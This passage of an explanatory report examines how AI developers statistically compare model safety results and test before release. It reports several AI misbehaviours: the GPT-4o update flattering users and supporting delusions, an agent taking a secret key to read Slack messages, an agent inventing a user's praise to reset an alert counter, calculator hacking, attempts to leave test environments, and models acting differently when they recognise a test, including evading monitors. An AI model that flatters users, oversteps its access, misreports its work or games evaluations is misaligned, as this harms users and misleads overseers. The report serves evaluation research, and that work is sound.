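| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | No |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | Yes |
| Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | 2.2 | Yes |
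| GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | No |

The three gaps that failed did so narrowly. The published accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would have passed without a correction or with Benjamini–Hochberg. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores and couldn't pair their answers question by question. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so three is best treated as an upper limit on the number of failures.

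### Why is "no significant regression" weak evidence?

A company replacing a model mostly wants to know that the new one isn't worse. Many companies report no statistically significant decline, but a test can miss a decline because it includes too few prompts. Suppose two models differ on 6% of prompts. In a cell of 50 prompts, they would differ on about three, and the exact McNemar test needs at least six to reach the 5% level. A company could run 112 such cells and find almost no significant declines, even if the new model did worse on most of the prompts where the two differed.

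A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new model is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The team chooses this margin, the largest loss it will accept, before the test. The invented results below use a margin of 1 point, so the new model passes only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above −1 point.

| Change in pass rate | 95% interval | Significant decline? | Non-inferior? |
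|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.4 to 0.8 | No | No |
| −0.3 | −0.8 to 0.2 | No | Yes |
| −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| −2.0 | −3.1 to −0.9 | Yes | No |

A change of −0.3 points with an interval from −1.4 to 0.8 isn't significant, because the interval includes zero. It still fails the non-inferiority test, because the true loss could be as large as 1.4 points, which is more than the margin allows. With more prompts, the same measured change could pass. A loss can also be real but small enough to accept, as with the change of −0.5.

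A finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out a serious decline. In Anthropic's child-safety conversations without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% (± 6%) and Mythos 5 in 89% (± 5%). Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's results as within the margin of error of recent models'. If the margins are 95% intervals, the change from Mythos 5 to Fable 5.1 is −5 points, with an interval from about −13 to +3, so there may have been no decline or a serious one. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in every conversation.

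OpenAI writes of GPT-6 Astra's image tests that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It gives no interval and no margin for an acceptable loss, so readers can't tell whether Astra would pass a non-inferiority test. The decline may well be noise, since a company that tests several categories should expect some scores to fall by chance. But OpenAI also describes Astra as "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations, and to support that claim for hateful images it would need evidence that any loss is small.

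Kaplan recommends that anyone who reports "no change" also state how large a change could have gone undetected. Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The difference should be zero, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the measurement.

### Writing a release rule

A release rule turns the results into a decision, and the team should write the rule before seeing the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice. The Network has evaluators document and approve their experiments, and draft the report, before they start work with the model.

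The most severe harms need fixed limits that don't depend on the baseline, because a new model could match the old one and still be dangerous. A company might require 95% confidence that the model helps with fewer than 0.1% of requests about biological weapons. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 independent prompts without a failure would be enough. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the company would have to fix the problem or test many more prompts before releasing the model.

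For other subjects, the company can let a new model do worse than the baseline by a set margin, but that margin has to suit the failure rate. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 0.10% of single requests about child safety. A margin of 1 percentage point would let that rate grow elevenfold, to 1.10%, but would let a 20% failure rate rise only to 21%.

Testing against a margin also takes many prompts. If two equally good models differ on 6% of prompts, the team needs about 4,700 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the new one is at most 1 point worse. If the model has to pass in all 16 policy areas, with 4,700 prompts in each, that chance drops to 0.8^16, or 3%, assuming independent results. Restoring it to 80% takes about 10,400 prompts per area. Requiring every area to pass needs no Holm correction, because a model that is too weak in any area still has at most a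 2.5% chance of passing there. But good models fail more often under this rule, so most teams will need wider margins or fewer, larger categories.

Small losses can also add up over several releases. If each new model is 0.8 points worse than the last, each could pass with a 1-point margin, but the total loss after five releases would be 4 points. The team can prevent this by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one.

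The rule has to cover trade-offs between harmful help and over-refusal. The company could require non-inferiority on both, but that would reject a model that is much safer and slightly more cautious. It could instead decide how many extra mistaken refusals it would accept for each additional harmful answer prevented, perhaps 50 for nerve agents and five for lock-picking. The stricter model in the earlier example wrongly refused about 20 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped, so it would pass on nerve agents but fail on lock-picking.

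Finally, people have to read the individual failures, because a pass rate counts an over-cautious grader's complaint and a working recipe for a poison as one failure each, and only the recipe should stop a release. The team can let reviewers block a model because of a single transcript, whatever the pass rates are.

The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose a company applied a 1-point margin to Anthropic's single harmful requests, with Fable 5 as the baseline for Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, the change in harmless answers is −2.3 points, with an interval from about −3.0 to −1.5, so the new model fails. On claude.ai, the change is −0.01 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.1, so it passes. Anthropic released the model in both settings, so it evidently did not hold the model without a system prompt to a 1-point margin. It encouraged businesses that build on the model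 to add their own safety instructions.

### What do developers disclose about their rules?

Companies are most explicit about how test results affect release when the tests cover dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the capability level they help to assess, High or Critical. Reaching one of these levels usually leads to stronger safeguards rather than a cancelled release. For instance, when Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for internal use.

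One of those safeguards is a set of alignment tests that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it widely. OpenAI introduced the tests along with an initial period of restricted use, and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. This gate comes earlier than most, since a model that acts as a coding agent can do damage inside the company long before its release. In its account of the gate, OpenAI doesn't identify the tests, give a pass mark or say whether any version of Astra failed.

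A published threshold also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but they already applied before the test, so a rule that allowed for them in advance would be more convincing.

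For ordinary safety tests, developers disclose even less. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports apparent failures by GPT-5.2 on images related to self-harm. OpenAI examined them by hand and found that some were grading errors. It concluded that the model "meets safety launch requirements", but did not state the requirements there.

Outside testers sometimes reveal more about how a company reached its decision. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the biosecurity group received the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6 and released the model on November 17. The updated version refused every request in that test, as versions with full production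 safeguards had done throughout.

An outside finding therefore led OpenAI to change the model within about a week. The perfect score afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI already knew which behaviour SecureBio had measured. New prompts of the same kind would be a better check.

### The case against a single score

A single safety score is easy to publish and rank, but it can rise while the model becomes more dangerous. If a model improves by 0.4 points in each of 15 policy areas and gets 5 points worse on child safety, its average over the 16 areas still rises by about 0.06 points.

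Kaplan saw something similar in a preliminary experiment with models deliberately fine-tuned on harmful advice. The overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the models had shifted on two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Because Kaplan had picked those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for both and reported only the new results. Any team that finds a surprising result in one of 112 cells can also retest it on new questions and report only those results.

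Averages also combine scores that aren't on the same scale. Anthropic scores long conversations with a different rubric for each risk area, so an average of those scores has no clear meaning. Including over-refusal makes the average even less useful, because a model that refuses everything would average 50%, the same as one that answers everything.

Weighting the areas by severity helps, but people will disagree about the weights, and a company could choose them after seeing the results. Reporting the worst area instead of the average tends to make that area look worse than it is. The lowest of 16 equally good areas should score about 1.8 standard errors too low, for the same reason that the best of many checkpoints scores too high.

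A combined score is useful because it is more precise. Pooling 112 cells of 50 prompts gives 5,600 prompts, and if the models differ on 6% of them, the standard error of the change is 0.33 points, compared with 3.5 points in a single cell. A pooled score can therefore detect a small decline spread across many subjects that would not be detectable in any single cell. It works well as a warning, as long as a good pooled score can't override a failure in one area.

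### What should a published comparison report?

Readers need at least the following to judge a claim that a new model is as safe as the old one:

- the number of prompts, and how many separate templates or scenarios they came from
- the exact version of each model, its settings, and any safeguards around it
- the change from the baseline in each category, with a 95% interval and the method behind it
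- the grader, and its error rates on both models
- the number of comparisons, and any correction for them
- the margins and hard limits, and whether the team set them in advance
- what people found when they read the failures

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to document how they combined repeated answers to a prompt. It recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk and warns that summary statistics aren't enough on their own.

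Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers versions, settings and the reading of transcripts well. Anthropic also traces the decline on single harmful requests to particular subjects. For those requests, however, it reports no number of prompts, no interval for the change between models, no margin and no correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals in its table of fixed adversarial prompts, but it doesn't state a margin for its safety comparisons with Sol either.

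Anthropic doesn't define "±" where it reports these tests, but it is probably a 95% interval. It must be wider than one standard error, because Fable 5.1's failure rate on child safety was 0.10% and its margin was 0.15 points. The standard error of a failure rate is never noticeably larger than the rate itself, and it gets that large only when a single prompt causes all the failures.

On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of 94.67% has a margin of 0.73 points, which implies about 3,600 answers by the simple formula for a 95% interval. The same calculation gives about 28,000 for the same model on claude.ai and 53,000 for Opus 5 without a system prompt. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, though one sentence under the table would have been enough. It may have collected far fewer answers in the first case, or calculated the margin differently, for instance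 by treating translations of a prompt as related.

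## Do test results predict behaviour after release?

A model can pass every test a company requires for release and still behave badly once people use it, if none of the tests cover the behaviour that changed. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update and started to withdraw it four days later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

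OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Results from its offline tests, which use prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were thinking more of its tone and style than of sycophancy.

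No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's policy of intended behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The update had good test results, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively.

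The updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea and support for delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

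The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before this episode, the tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. Afterwards it promised to treat hallucination, deception and problems with the model's personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and committed to announcing even subtle updates and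 their known limitations.

OpenAI was clearly right to add the missing test. Judging how much weight testers' impressions deserve is harder, because OpenAI doesn't mention how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A company could find out by having testers record a verdict before each release and checking them a few months later.

### What does live comparison add?

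In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to the old or the new model and compares the results. The prompts are real and current, the conversations develop in response to the model's answers, and all the product's safeguards are in place. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but the models answer different prompts, so the company loses the precision of a paired comparison. Suppose the old model gives a certain kind of harmful answer in 1 of 10,000 messages and the new model doubles that rate. By the sample-size formula for unpaired tests, the company would need to grade about 235,000 independent messages from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

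Companies usually rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product. These signals can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose 5% of conversations are about personal decisions, and flattery raises the approval rate in those conversations from 60% to 75% without affecting the rest. Overall approval then rises by 0.75 percentage points, and the flattery looks like an improvement in the A/B test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the same problem in training, where a model can exploit the quirks of the people who rate it without giving better answers.

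Users also rate answers before they know how the advice will turn out. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may rate the answer highly that evening and regret following it a month later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up ratings were also both a measure in the A/B test and a reward in the update's training. Good ratings in the test therefore showed that the training had worked, but they were not independent evidence that the answers were better.

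A better live comparison is to grade a random sample of answers from both groups against a rubric, as OpenAI did when it measured sycophancy in live GPT-5 responses later that year.

Companies can also release a model gradually, for instance to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if something goes wrong. The GPT-4o update reached everyone by its second day, but OpenAI needed two more days to recognise the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a week at 1% would have reached about 5 million people. That would probably have been enough for complaints to surface, while the other 495 million kept the old version.

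Companies often release a model to their own staff first. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1, it found behaviour that nobody would think to write a test prompt for. In one case, the model was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reset the counter after claiming that a user, whose name it had invented, had told it "well done Claude!" Erratic behaviour of this kind appeared in fewer than 1 in 100,000 monitored completions, so a test of 1,000 prompts would have had at most a 1% chance of producing an example.

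### Deployment simulation

Deployment simulation tests a new model on recorded conversations, which avoids exposing real people to a model that may be worse, as A/B tests do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions then count each known kind to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the rates.

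Because the sample is random, the rates need no correction for difficulty, unlike those from the Production Benchmarks. But the method covers only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model. It also can't show what people will ask once they discover the new model can do more.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Companies therefore still need difficult prompts and red-teamers to test for the most serious risks.

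### Did the forecasts come true?

Williams and colleagues checked forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a version of the method updated after the model's release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate would typically be about 15 or 7.

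The study also tested how well OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are conversations that earlier models handled badly, predict real behaviour. System cards rely on this kind of test most. Where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The challenging prompts cover only the categories of disallowed content, and in those the simulation was right 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%. The sample was small, and these percentages would fit 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, but 54% is still hardly better than chance.

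The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, in which each rate stays the same as the previous model's. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate.

| Change in the real rate | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Smaller | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
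| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues emphasise its success in the first row, but nobody knows before release which categories will fall there. Dividing the categories by how much their rates changed also favours the simulation in the first row, where a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong, and favours that forecast in the second, where it is bound to be nearly right. The stronger argument for simulation is that a forecast of no change can never predict a new problem.

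The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

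A company can probably fix much of that, and an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But an occasional 21-fold error is a serious problem for a release rule with a hard limit. A forecast of 0.01% would pass a limit of 0.1%, even though the real rate could be 0.2%. The same automated graders produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so both would omit any type of misbehaviour that the graders consistently overlook.

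Outsiders can use the method too. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results still identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

### Astra on 54,218 recorded tasks

OpenAI used a deployment simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its staff's programming tasks. The tasks came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files. An untested model doing this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so a second model simulated the tools. The second model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the user's files.

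Astra had 34 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. All 34 were at severity 3, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, though Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

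The improvement is smaller than in the tests OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour. On the planted targets described earlier, the rate fell from Sol's 55.4% to zero. In simulated office work, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, or from 8.0% to 3.0% with the default confirmation policy. OpenAI's 2025 mental-health results mostly showed the same pattern, with larger gains on hard prompts than in ordinary traffic.

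OpenAI regards the 53% as evidence about its own internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for customers, who give the model different work. The simulation was also not quite realistic. When a judge model was shown a real and a simulated version of the same turn, it picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, in which case part of the reduction is measurement error. That error could explain the whole reduction only if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch a bad turn by Astra as one by Sol.

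### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose that a model fails 5% of prompts when it takes them for real requests and 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test prompts as tests, it fails 3% of the test prompts overall. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it fails 4.8% of real requests overall. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would make the 3% estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 4.8%.

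Test awareness can also distort a comparison with the baseline. If the old model otherwise behaves like the new one but recognises only 10% of the test prompts, its failure rate on the test is 4.6%. The new model then appears to fail a third less often, although the two differ only in how often they recognise tests.

Keeping prompts out of the training data doesn't prevent a model from recognising tests, because it can recognise a type of test without having seen the particular prompt. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written while doing the work for signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, or was thinking about how someone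 would grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Suspects an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasons about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row shows what the model can work out when asked, and the other two show what it wrote unprompted. A model that could identify nearly every test when asked often showed no sign, while working, of considering whether it was being tested.

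Newer models often show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. In Apollo Research's tests for deception, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given this awareness and only three days of testing.

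Part of the increase comes from ordinary training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier model, o3, wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of one training stage and in 20.6% by the end. That stage rewarded ability and included no alignment exercises.

Evaluators can exclude the cases in which a model mentions a test. In the Codex simulation, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's lead, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic looked for such cases with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one long simulated conversation,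 an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 responded well to an emotionally dependent user. The tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic found cases in which the model apparently treated the situation as fake, set up to test whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic had picked these transcripts because they were already suspicious, so they don't show how often recognising a test makes a model look better or worse.

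In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised them. According to the passage Willison (2025) quotes, the set consisted of many variants of only three extreme scenarios, such as blackmail. More varied and ordinary prompts should be harder to recognise. Recorded conversations are the most convincing source of prompts, but they rarely contain the extreme situations these tests are about. Ivanov built LURE, a set of alignment tests, to address this problem, and reports that the tests are indistinguishable from production data. Any team can check its own prompts in a similar way, by mixing them with real ones and asking the tested model to tell them apart.

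### Faulty test runs

Sometimes a fault in the software that runs the prompts makes the scores wrong, even when the prompts are sound. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, after the wrong ones had been public for 19 days. The values here are the corrected ones, adjusted for answer length as described earlier.

| Test | Unadjusted score | Average characters | Adjusted score | Lead over Sol |
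|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 | 3.5 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.4 | 1,742 | 95.5 | 0.0 |

The revised card gives neither the earlier values nor the setting that was wrong, so readers can't tell how large the error was or whether it could have affected other tests. Anyone can recalculate the four adjusted scores from the other two columns, and all are correct. That check catches arithmetic errors, but it would not reveal a misconfigured run, because its numbers can be just as consistent as those from a correct run.

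Anthropic gives more detail about an error by Gray Swan, which tests Anthropic's models against planted instructions. Earlier system cards had included results for Claude 5 models "without thinking", but the models had been reasoning before they answered. Gray Swan's software left the thinking setting blank, and the default for the newest models had changed to on. The software itself had not changed, so a review of its code might easily have missed the problem.

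A team can catch many of these faults by recording both the settings it requested and what actually happened, such as which model answered and how much it reasoned. The team can also rerun an old model whose score it knows, put some deliberately good and bad answers through the grader, and count the answers that are empty or cut off. A surprisingly good result deserves the same checks as a surprisingly bad one, because a team that investigates only disappointing scores will miss errors that inflate scores.

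### Reported failures return as prompts

After release, users, staff and outside testers report failures, and companies turn many of these into new test prompts. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users flagged an error. It measures whether the new model repeats that error and whether it makes any error at all, since a model can correct the flagged mistake and introduce another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also tests new models on attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds. Anthropic added measures of attempts to leave a test environment after outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught its models making such attempts.

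Each reported failure can go into training, to fix the problem, or into the test set, to show whether the fix worked. If it goes into both, the test may show only that the model has learned the answer to that prompt. Suppose a company has 300 reported failures and trains on half of them, keeping reports from the same user or about the same situation in the same half. The new model then passes 96% of the training half and 78% of the test half. The 18-point gap suggests that part of the fix works only on the prompts used in training. If the company had trained on all 300 and tested on them again, it would have seen a pass rate of about 96% and concluded that the problem was nearly solved. As with any set of past failures, the team also has to rerun the old model on the test half for comparison.

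A team may have only one report of a serious failure, which it can't split between training and testing. It can train on that report and have experts who haven't seen the training examples write new test prompts about the same kind of situation. Similarly, Anthropic's alignment tests share no prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with its training, except where it notes otherwise.

Even the half held out for testing becomes less reliable if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* warns that this cycle could favour models that behave well only when they expect to be checked. After each release, the team can move the old test prompts into training and build the next test from new reports that have not yet influenced the model.
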